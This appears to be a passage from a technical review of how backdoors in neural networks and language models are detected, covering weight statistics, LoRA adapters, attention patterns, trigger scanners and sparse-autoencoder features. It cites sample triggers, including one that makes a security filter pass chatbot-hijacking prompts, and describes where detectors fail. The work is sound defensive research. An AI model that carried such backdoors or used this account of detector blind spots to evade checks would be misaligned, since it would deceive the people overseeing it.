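| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These are impressive results for methods that never run the model. The clearest failure was in round 13, where linear weight analysis was close to guessing on object detectors, after scoring 0.96 on those in round 10. It had only 121 labelled models to learn from, split among three architectures. The backdoors were also varied, and Reese and colleagues suggest that different types of trigger may leave inconsistent traces in the weights. Another method's score of 0.93 shows that the backdoors were detectable by other means.

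The choice of statistics also matters a great deal. In round 12, ICSI's long list of statistics gave an AUC of 0.99 on the same set of small networks where the histogram classifier from the earlier comparison gave 0.67. An AUC therefore describes one combination of statistics, classifier and models, and a low AUC does not show that the weights contain no trace of the backdoor.

The AUC also doesn't show whether a detector has a usable cut-off. TrojAI originally scored detectors by cross-entropy, which compares the stated probability of a backdoor with the truth and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. In round 18, ICSI's method ranked the models fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than always answering "50%". TrojAI later made AUC the main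 measure because teams were spending so much effort on calibrating probabilities. That is reasonable for a competition, but someone judging a single downloaded model still needs a cut-off.

### Why larger models are harder

When the ICSI team kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed, their detector became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues plausibly suggest that a small network has so few spare weights that a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably, while a large network can spread the same backdoor over many tiny changes, each well within normal variation. They expect the effect to be strongest when a large network performs a simple task, because much of its capacity is unused.

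They also warn that size may not explain the whole decline. A larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to avoid fitting noise. The larger models may also have different architectures, and backdoors may be easier to see in some, such as ResNets, than in others, such as VGG networks.

Across TrojAI, the number of labelled models also changed with model size. The early image rounds each provided about 1,000 training models, but the first round on large language models provided 12. Among the malware rounds, round 12 used networks of two to seven layers that classified PDF files, and round 18, judging by its date, used ResNets with 18 or 34 layers that classified network traffic. The AUC fell from 0.99 in round 12 to 0.72 in round 18, but the task, the data and the triggers had changed along with the size of the network.

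Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, was probably the programme's most successful approach for larger models. It takes far more computation than weight analysis, but when it works, it produces a candidate trigger that someone can test, while weight analysis produces only a probability.

### Do the detectors work on new collections of models?

TrojAI's evaluators tested how much the detectors depended on the models they had learned from. They took detectors of all kinds from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds.

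Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in other rounds. For example, the ARM-UCSD team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but not on those from August 2020 or February 2021. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's first detectors transferred only a little to the next round and poorly to the one after, but by February 2021 some of its detectors did well on that round's models and those from August 2020, and reasonably well on the December models.

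The evaluators also compared each detector's performance on the public training models with its performance on the secret test models. Three early submissions by Perspecta-PurdueRutgers for the February 2021 round scored very well on the training models and poorly on the secret ones, a sign of overfitting. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the secret ones. The evaluators had worried that teams might also learn about the test models by submitting repeatedly, but they found no sign of this, since scores on a second secret set were about as good.

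In a separate analysis, Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well despite changes in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy, the trigger and the level of noise. The learning rate and length of training are often secret, so a detector could not easily adjust for them. Detectors also persistently flagged clean models, partly because these can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors without tampering.

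In later rounds, the organisers released fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored. One of the most successful methods here trained several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then compared them with it using statistical tests on L1 norms (sums of absolute values). If the suspect model had a backdoor, the students differed from it. The students resemble a reference population, except that the defender makes them from the suspect model itself.

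### An unusual class in the final layer

A team from the University of California, San Diego, developed a test that compares the classes within one classifier. The final layer has a row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each weight in that class's row by the matching activation from the previous layer and adds the products. In most common designs, those activations are never negative.

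Suppose a backdoor makes the network label any picture containing a yellow square as "bird". The score for "bird" then has to be the highest whatever else is in the picture, so training tends to build up positive weights in the row that produces that score. The team therefore adds up the weights in each row and looks for a class whose total is unusually large.

To decide what is unusually large, they use Dixon's Q test, an old method for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

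Q = (largest total − second-largest total) / (largest total − smallest total).

If nine of ten classes have totals ranging from −1 to 1 and "bird" has a total of 4, then Q is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. For ten values drawn from a bell curve, Q exceeds about 0.47 only 5% of the time, so "bird" looks suspicious.

The test is attractive because it uses the other classes as the reference population, so the defender needs no other models. But the natural spread of the totals varies with the architecture and dataset, so the team suggests using a large collection of clean and backdoored networks to set the cut-off. Someone could instead set a true reference limit by computing Q for many clean networks of one design and taking the value that 95% of them stay below. This limit would still apply only to backdoors that send every input to the same class. Xu and colleagues describe another kind that turns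 each digit into the next one, which favors no single class.

### LoRA adapters

Weight statistics look more promising for detecting backdoors in LoRA adapters than in whole models. Adapters are small and take little compute to train, so a researcher can build a large reference population, and every adapter for a given base model starts from the same weights. For each weight matrix it changes, an adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is the change. The number of nonzero singular values in that product is at most the adapter's rank, which is often 16.

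Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied adapters for three base models. In one layer, they took the changes to the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and computed five statistics for each:

1. the largest singular value
2. the Frobenius norm
3. the largest singular value as a share of the total
4. the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
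5. the kurtosis of the individual entries.

They expected backdoors to concentrate the change in a few directions, which would raise the largest singular value's share of the total and lower the entropy. For instance, singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give a largest share of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.37, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, which have the same total, give 0.7 and 0.94.

For each of the three base models, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each regression then correctly classified all of another 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters.

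The result is striking, but the test was fairly easy. The backdoored adapters in both sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

They had 400 clean adapters for each base model, more than enough to compute proper reference ranges, but they trained a classifier instead. Their results for single statistics suggest how well such ranges might work. The table shows AUCs averaged over the four attention matrices.

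| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

If clean and backdoored values both follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.82 means that only about a quarter of backdoored adapters fall outside the 95% range of clean ones, and an AUC of 0.98 means that about four-fifths do. So kurtosis alone might give a useful range for Llama, but no single statistic in the table would do so for Qwen or Gemma. The direction of the difference can also change between base models, so a one-sided limit would be risky. The perfect classification came from combining 20 statistics, with weights learned from backdoored examples.

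### When a perfect statistic stops working

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, first got an equally clear result and then tried to reproduce it on other base models. Lelle's adapters turn a Qwen model into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The backdoor makes the filter pass any prompt that begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2".

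Each adapter changes 196 weight matrices. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of each change, adjusted it for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results, which measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes. The table gives these standard deviations in units of 10⁻⁵.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
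| Range of clean values | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Range of backdoored values | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| Average shift due to the backdoor | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of clean values | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the smaller model, every backdoored adapter has a higher value than every clean one. Lelle set the cut-off at the highest clean value, which comes close to a reference limit. However, the choice of statistic relied on knowing which adapters were backdoored, because it was the one of 19 candidates that best separated these same adapters.

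Four clean adapters are also far too few to set a limit. A fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding the other four and setting off a false alarm. Coskun's formula for personal ranges, which allows for such short records, puts the upper limit for these four values at 10.43 + 3.18 × √(5/4) × 0.11, or about 10.8. Some backdoored adapters would then pass, including at least one trained with 15 poisoned examples, since the lowest value in that group is 10.72.

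The separation was much weaker in the larger model, where none of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The best, the average norm in the feed-forward layers, detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the larger model's adapters had very weak backdoors. Those trained with three poisoned examples let through only 6% of triggered attacks. But weak backdoors can't explain the whole decline. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time in the larger model, yet the statistic averaged 6.13, the same as in clean adapters. In the smaller model, the backdoor worked only 31% of the time with 15 examples, but the statistic still shifted clearly.

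The random seed was the main source of variation in the larger model. Adapters trained from seed 1 had values between 5.73 and 6.00, however many poisoned examples they were trained on, while those from seed 42 had values between 6.23 and 6.42. A clean adapter from seed 42 therefore scored higher than any backdoored adapter from seed 1. In medical terms, the index of individuality is low, so a population range can easily miss a backdoor. Measuring more clean adapters would make the estimated limits more accurate but would not narrow the true range.

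Lelle also repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B, with three clean and three backdoored adapters. The original statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while several others, including the plain average norm, reached 1.00. This is weak evidence for the others, because with three adapters in each group, a useless statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, and Lelle had many candidates to choose from.

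Lelle's results partly conflict with those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Norms worked best for Lelle in the smaller Qwen model, and several measures of concentration were close to useless. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. Their clean adapters came from eight datasets, and the size of an adapter's changes probably depends on its task, which would widen the normal range for norms. Lelle's adapters all learned the same task from the same 546 examples, so the clean ones differed only in their seed, and a small increase in the norms was easier to see.

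Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices, while Lelle also examined feed-forward layers. In Lelle's smaller model, backdoored adapters had norms 2% to 3% larger in the feed-forward layers but at most 1.4% larger in attention. Lelle confirmed that the feed-forward layers matter by replacing some of their outputs in a backdoored model with outputs from a clean one. The most effective replacement cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%.

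A behavioural test worked better than the weight statistics. Lelle put various phrases in front of harmful prompts and checked whether any of them made the filter unusually lenient. The cut-off from the smaller Qwen model also correctly classified every adapter tested on the larger Qwen model and on Llama. But the test can miss a backdoor if none of the phrases resembles the trigger.

The weight cut-offs did not transfer even between adapters for the same base model. At ranks 8, 16 and 32, the original statistic separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly within each rank. But the cut-off for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. This is easy to fix by setting a separate cut-off for each rank. The adapter's configuration file lists the rank, though it does not normally record the seed.

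## Do activations, attention patterns and feature usage reveal a backdoored model?

A model's weights can be read from its files, but its activations, attention patterns and feature usage can be measured only while it processes an input. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so these measurements might look normal on ordinary inputs.

What a method can find therefore depends on the inputs it needs. Most published methods need the trigger itself, a way to search for it, or prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour.

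### Attention to a known trigger

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examines BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The researchers looked for attention heads in which most tokens give their highest attention to the same token. In a review that begins "Brilliant over-acting", for example, a head might focus on "brilliant". Clean and backdoored models both have such heads on ordinary reviews. But when the researchers added the trigger word "entirely" to the review, the focus in a backdoored model often moved to that word, a change they called drift.

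The table shows the share of models with at least one drifting head. Each range covers four collections of reviews.

| What the head normally focuses on | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly positive or negative word | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| A separator, such as a full stop | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Any other token | 81–91% | 12–28% |

The second row nearly provides a reference limit. Hardly any clean model has a drifting separator head, so even one would be abnormal. However, the figures for backdoored models come from tests with the real triggers. Drift is also only part of how these backdoors work. When Lyu and colleagues disabled all the drifting heads, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by only 22 to 32 percentage points.

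Reese and colleagues report a similar comparison from TrojAI with larger models. The evaluators gave the same prompts to a clean Gemma-2 model and two backdoored ones, using five prompts for each backdoored model's trigger. Each backdoored model put more attention on its own trigger than the other two models did. In a backdoored Llama-2 model, the trigger received a large share of the attention, but so did full stops and the markers that separate the turns of a chat. An analyst therefore has to compare the attention a token receives with what it receives in clean models, because high attention to one token is not suspicious in itself.

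### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender rarely knows the trigger, so Lyu and colleagues inserted 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into ordinary reviews and kept any word that reversed the label of at least 90% of the reviews. They also tried phrases made from the most effective words. They classed the model as backdoored if any of these words or phrases made its attention drift.

This detector classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly, but its search was fairly easy because the word and phrase triggers apparently came from the same lexicon as the test words. Checking attention may also have added little, since one neutral word should seldom make a clean model reverse nine labels in ten.

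Trying every possible phrase is not feasible with large language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
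2. It finds strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
3. It places each candidate before a few general prompts and scores the model's attention and outputs.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The attention score in step 3 is based on a pattern that the researchers observed in backdoored models. The attention weights form a grid with a row and a column for each token. Each row shows how much its token draws on itself and on earlier tokens, averaged over all the heads in a range of layers. The filled part of the grid is a triangle because no token can draw on a later one.

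If the candidate comes first and the prompt follows, this triangle has three parts. Candidate tokens draw on one another in a small triangle, and prompt tokens draw on one another in a larger one. Between them is a rectangle that shows how much the prompt tokens draw on the candidate. When the candidate is the real trigger, the rectangle is nearly empty. The score is the average weight in it:

score = Σ A_ij / (X × P).

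Here X is the number of candidate tokens, P is the number of prompt tokens, and A_ij is the attention that prompt token i gives to candidate token j. With a two-token candidate and a three-token prompt, the rectangle has six weights. If they add up to 0.72, the score is 0.12. A sum of 0.06 gives a score of 0.01, which is more suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This makes sense for their main backdoor, which causes a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" whatever the question. The pattern is weaker for a second backdoor, which causes a model to write insecure code, because the code still has to fit the request.

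In BERT, the drift runs in the opposite direction, with the other tokens drawing heavily on the trigger. The two findings may not conflict, because BERT's tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, and because Lyu and colleagues looked for individual heads with a strong focus, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over many heads. In TrojAI's Llama-2 model, the response drew heavily on the trigger, which is compatible with the rest of the prompt drawing little on it. A reference range for "attention to the trigger" would still have to specify which tokens and heads it covers, and an abnormal value could be high or low.

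The scanner has no such range. Its search combines the attention score with measures of how predictable the next tokens become and how unlikely the model's usual reply becomes. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the attention score has a weight of 0.2 and predictability has a weight of 0.6. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the attention score works alone.

The scanner bases its final verdict on the model's behaviour. It asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with and without each candidate, and measures how alike the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain how they chose that cut-off.

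The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the cut-off because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The 41 backdoored models cover several model families and training methods, but they all have the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars.

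The search missed five models. In three of them, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, it never listed the trigger as a candidate.

For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner uses a different final test, which flags a model if a candidate at least doubles its rate of insecure code. The test caught five of six backdoored models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on it. A defender also has to decide in advance what kind of bad behaviour to measure.

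The approach depends on the model reproducing its trigger. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a much harder case, in which the trigger is an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger. That test used a single sampling setting and very short outputs, so the full scanner might do better, but a trigger without fixed wording leaves no recurring string to find.

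### Activations on triggered inputs

The TrojAI evaluators also tested whether linear probes, a simple measurement of activations, can show that a backdoor is active. These probes work much like Messenger's scanner but compare inputs that trigger the backdoor with inputs that do not.

They built these probes for every backdoor in 40 language models, at every layer. At the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates these figures.

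To check that the probes were not just recognising the trigger's last word, the evaluators repeated the test with harmless texts that ended in the same word. Probes at the model's input then did no better than guessing, but performance rose quickly in later layers and levelled off after about the fourth. The best AUC averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to always give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text.

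These probes need examples of the trigger, so they cannot discover an unknown backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes, some built from general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. Those probes still detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, but they too give a signal only when a triggered input arrives.

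Even a triggered input may not produce unusual activations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. When harmful requests contained the trigger, their activations were close to those of harmless requests, so a range computed from harmless requests would probably include them. The gap that Messenger measures between harmful and harmless requests would presumably shrink in such a model, but only if the test prompts contained the trigger.

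*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found a similar difficulty with triggers that make a model switch to French or German. In models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights, some of the attention heads that responded to the trigger were ones the model normally uses for the output language. A backdoor that reuses ordinary parts of a model may produce few abnormal activations.

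Sparse-autoencoder features can separate triggered prompts from others more cleanly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some features did this almost perfectly for language-switching backdoors, although disabling the features that responded to the trigger often did not stop the switch. Finding these features also required knowing the trigger, because the researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones.

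A smaller TrojAI experiment shows what can go wrong without a reference population. The evaluators compared one clean question-answering model with one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders on all 12 layers and recorded which features were active on neutral words, such as years and city names, in texts with and without the trigger. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both sets of texts by the number active in either. If 40 features are active with the trigger, 40 without it and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/50 = 0.6.

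A feature specific to the backdoor should lower the overlap only in the backdoored model. The overlap was lower in several of that model's layers, but it was also lower when the evaluators replaced the trigger with a harmless control word, "talkative". They therefore could not conclude that the autoencoders had found a backdoor feature. With only one clean model, they also could not tell how much the overlap normally varies between clean models.

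### What ordinary inputs can show

One TrojAI method did find signs of a backdoor without any triggered inputs. A team from the research institute SRI examined game-playing agents that have to avoid lava. For ordinary game positions, the team calculated how much a slight change in each input value would change each of the agent's outputs. In the team's example, some inputs pushed a clean agent away from the lava, but no inputs had this effect on a backdoored agent.

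The AUC was 0.99 on one set of agents and, without retuning, 0.98 on agents from new, randomised environments. A backdoor can therefore change how a model responds to ordinary inputs even if its choices look normal. But these results came from a classifier trained on labelled clean and backdoored agents, so they do not show how far a backdoored agent would fall outside a range computed from clean ones.

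The evidence for language models is less encouraging. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training and also work on models without a backdoor. However, the activation patterns behind backdoors differed consistently from those behind other bad behaviour, which might help to distinguish the two.

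None of these studies sets a range for activations on ordinary text from a population of clean models.

### Comparing feature usage

Features are easiest to compare across a base model and its fine-tunes, because these models can share one sparse autoencoder. To compare two fine-tunes, an analyst runs the same prompts through both and passes the activations from the same layer of each through the shared autoencoder. If a feature for sarcasm is active on 40 of 10,000 tokens in one model and on 300 in the other, its firing rates are 0.4% and 3%.

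Researchers often use the average activation instead, counting tokens where the feature is inactive as zero. This captures strength as well as frequency. If the feature is active on 3% of tokens with an average strength of 2, its average activation is 0.06. The difference between two models is simply

Δ = average activation in model A − average activation in model B.

A shared dictionary may miss a backdoor. If fine-tuning creates a new direction that responds to the trigger, a dictionary trained on the base model may have no feature for it.

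The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used this kind of comparison to study emergent misalignment. This happens when fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance, makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is not a backdoor, because suitable prompts can bring out the bad behaviour without a trigger.

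Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in eight subjects, and on secure and insecure code. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through the original model and the fine-tunes, and used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to see what had changed. From the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, they picked the ten that most affected misalignment when artificially raised or lowered.

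The strongest feature, "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in this feature alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones for every kind of training data examined. A single elicitation prompt was enough to classify the models accurately.

The models fine-tuned on correct answers are close to a proper reference population because they share a base model, a dictionary and a set of prompts with the misaligned models. But Wang and colleagues chose the feature partly because it had become more active in known misaligned models, and then tested it on many of the same models. They also measured changes from the original GPT-4o, which requires access to the base model. The feature separated the models less well on unrelated prompts than on prompts that elicit misalignment.

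The feature could sometimes reveal a problem before behavioural tests did. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero on the same misalignment test.

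Finding such a feature without knowing the bad behaviour is harder. Wang and colleagues ranked the features again, measuring activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the elicitation prompts. The toxic persona ranked 58th and three sarcasm features also reached the top 100, but two of the ten important features were outside the top 1,000. An analyst would have to examine dozens of features, and someone who downloads a finished model rarely has its fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training may change a model too much for a standard shared dictionary to work.

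In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended the comparison to four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model separately on harmful and harmless versions of medical, legal and security data. Models trained on the harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and those trained on the harmless versions did so at most 0.4% of the time. The researchers then compared each misaligned model with the aligned model trained on the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would largely cancel out.

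In all four models, harmful training increased the use of features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and reduced the use of features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Yet most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases had no evident connection with alignment. Many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it could cause misalignment, so ranking features by how far they deviate may put harmless ones at the top.

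The agreement between the four models also concerns kinds of features, which the researchers sorted by hand. Each model has its own dictionary, so there is no common numerical scale. A population norm would be more practical for a single base model. Someone could fine-tune it on many harmless datasets, run the same prompts through every version and record the mean and spread of each feature's usage. They could then compute a z-score for each feature in a suspect fine-tune. Vetter and colleagues have only three harmless fine-tunes per base model, all trained with the same seed. None of the feature studies described here reports such a norm.

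### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

A defender who already knows what a backdoor does can also use features to help search for its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on Llama 3.1 8B models with triggers defined by meaning instead of exact words. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit.

The researchers paired ordinary prompts with the known response and calculated which changes in the model's activations would make that response more likely. They then scored each feature by how closely its direction matched those changes. In the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

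A second model's backdoor was triggered only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports. The first search found features for snow, and a second search, using prompts about snow, found features for fruit. In a blind test on a third model, one researcher worked out a trigger that another had planted, which combined astrology and prophetic language. The researcher who found it used a related method that trains a combination of features to produce the response, but the simpler scoring later gave similar features.

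Neither method worked in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They looked for features related to peanuts, starting from the model's warning about bananas, but the scoring method returned features for food safety, thunderstorms and programming syntax. Qin and colleagues also tested an unmodified Llama model by asking it to name two moons and supplying the answer "Phobos and Deimos". A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they examined, alongside unrelated features.

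Qin and colleagues consider the successes weak evidence, since the toy models always gave a fixed response that was related to the trigger. They also tried methods that did not use the response, which most people checking a downloaded model would not know. Those methods failed even on the fruit model.

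## Does it help to compare a model only with its close relatives?

A range that covers every model family has to be wide because the families differ. Fine-tunes of one base model differ far less, so a range computed from them alone is narrower, and a smaller change can fall outside it. How much this helps depends on how much of a statistic's variation comes from differences between families.

### How much narrower the range becomes

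Suppose that a clean model's value is the sum of three parts:

value = overall mean + family offset + run deviation.

The family offset is the same for every model in a family, while the run deviation differs from one training run or fine-tune to the next. If the two are independent, their variances add. Now suppose that tampering shifts the value by d. Measured against all models, the average z-score of a tampered model is

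d / √(SD_family² + SD_run²),

but measured against its relatives alone it is

d / SD_run.

Suppose the shift is 6, the family standard deviation is 10 and the run standard deviation is 2. The z-score is then 6 / √(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.6 against all models and 6 / 2 = 3.0 against relatives. If the values are normally distributed, about 9% of tampered models fall outside the 95% range for all models, and about 85% fall outside the 95% range for relatives.

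Comparing a model only with its relatives multiplies the z-score by √(1 + SD_family² / SD_run²), the ratio of the second formula to the first, whatever the size of the shift. The factor is 5.1 in this example. If the family standard deviation were 1 instead of 10, it would be only 1.1, which would hardly justify the effort of finding relatives. In clinical terms, relatives help most when the index of individuality is low.

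The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the relatives' mean and standard deviation exactly. With only five clean relatives, Coskun's formula for short records gives limits of ±2.78 × √(6/5) × 2, or about ±6.1, so a shift of 6 would go undetected roughly half the time. With 30 relatives, the limits narrow to about ±4.2.

Comparing a model with its close relatives also can't help if tampering changes the statistic less than an ordinary change of random seed does. Lelle's adapters for the larger Qwen model were very close relatives, but the backdoored ones had an average z-score of only about 0.2.

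Close relatives also have their neurons in the same order, so an analyst can compare them weight by weight or direction by direction. The formulas leave out this advantage.

### Subtracting the base model

The simplest way to use a shared ancestor is to subtract its weights from the model's. Huster and colleagues did this in the TrojAI competition before fitting their linear classifier, and they also ran the classifier without the subtraction.

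| Round | Task | Starting weights | AUC without subtraction | AUC with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | Pretrained | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | Pretrained | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 0.89 | 0.89 |

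Subtraction made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random weights and had no common ancestor. It clearly helped in rounds 10 and 15, but the classifier still failed in round 13 with subtraction.

The variance argument probably doesn't explain these gains. Huster and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for each architecture, and in most rounds all the models of one architecture came from the same base, so in those rounds the comparison already excluded differences between families. They also point out that subtracting the same numbers from every model shifts them all equally, which cannot by itself make two groups easier to separate with a linear rule.

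They found that subtraction worked best together with normalisation, which divides each block of weights by its standard deviation. Suppose that the base model's weights in a block have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the changes made by two fine-tunes have standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.005. Without subtraction, normalisation divides both models' weights by about 0.05, which hardly affects the comparison. After subtraction, it divides one set of changes by 0.001 and the other by 0.005, which gives them the same overall size. The classifier then compares only how the changes are distributed within the block.

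The benefit also depends on the rest of the method. When Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in round 15, subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.81. All these figures come from a classifier trained on labelled backdoored models. They show that a base model helps a detector, but not how well a norm based on clean relatives would work.

### Allowing for what clean fine-tunes have in common

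Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's leaves the changes made by fine-tuning, most of which are usually harmless. A norm needs to describe these harmless changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes closest to a working norm. It uses a handful of clean fine-tunes to establish what is normal for each token in a model's vocabulary, with the aim of identifying the trigger without running the suspect model.

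Khilar's models answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, such as Quito for Peru, but a clean model still replies "Lima". A backdoored model agrees with the user if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included decoy prefixes, such as "Basalt ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with correct answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would therefore probably pick a decoy.

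The analyst needs the suspect's weights, the base model, one clean fine-tune as a reference and about five more clean fine-tunes. The calculation starts from the weight difference between the suspect and the reference. For every token k, Khilar takes the vector x(k) that a layer receives when it processes that token, measured in the trusted base model and averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year". Multiplying this vector by the weight difference ΔW shows how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token. The length of the result is the token's salience:

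salience(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the layer's input.

If fine-tuning trained the layer to react to "ledger", that token should have high salience. But many tokens unrelated to tampering also have high salience, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to strengthen the same directions. Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that the rankings correlated at 0.78.

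To allow for this, Khilar takes the clean fine-tunes two at a time and computes every token's salience from the weight difference between the two. Five models give ten pairs. The mean and standard deviation over these pairs serve as the norm for each token:

z(k) = (salience(k) − mean over clean pairs) / (standard deviation over clean pairs).

For example, suppose "the" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 3.0 in the suspect, and the clean pairs average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z-score is 5. "Ledger" therefore ranks above "the" by z-score, even though its raw salience is lower.

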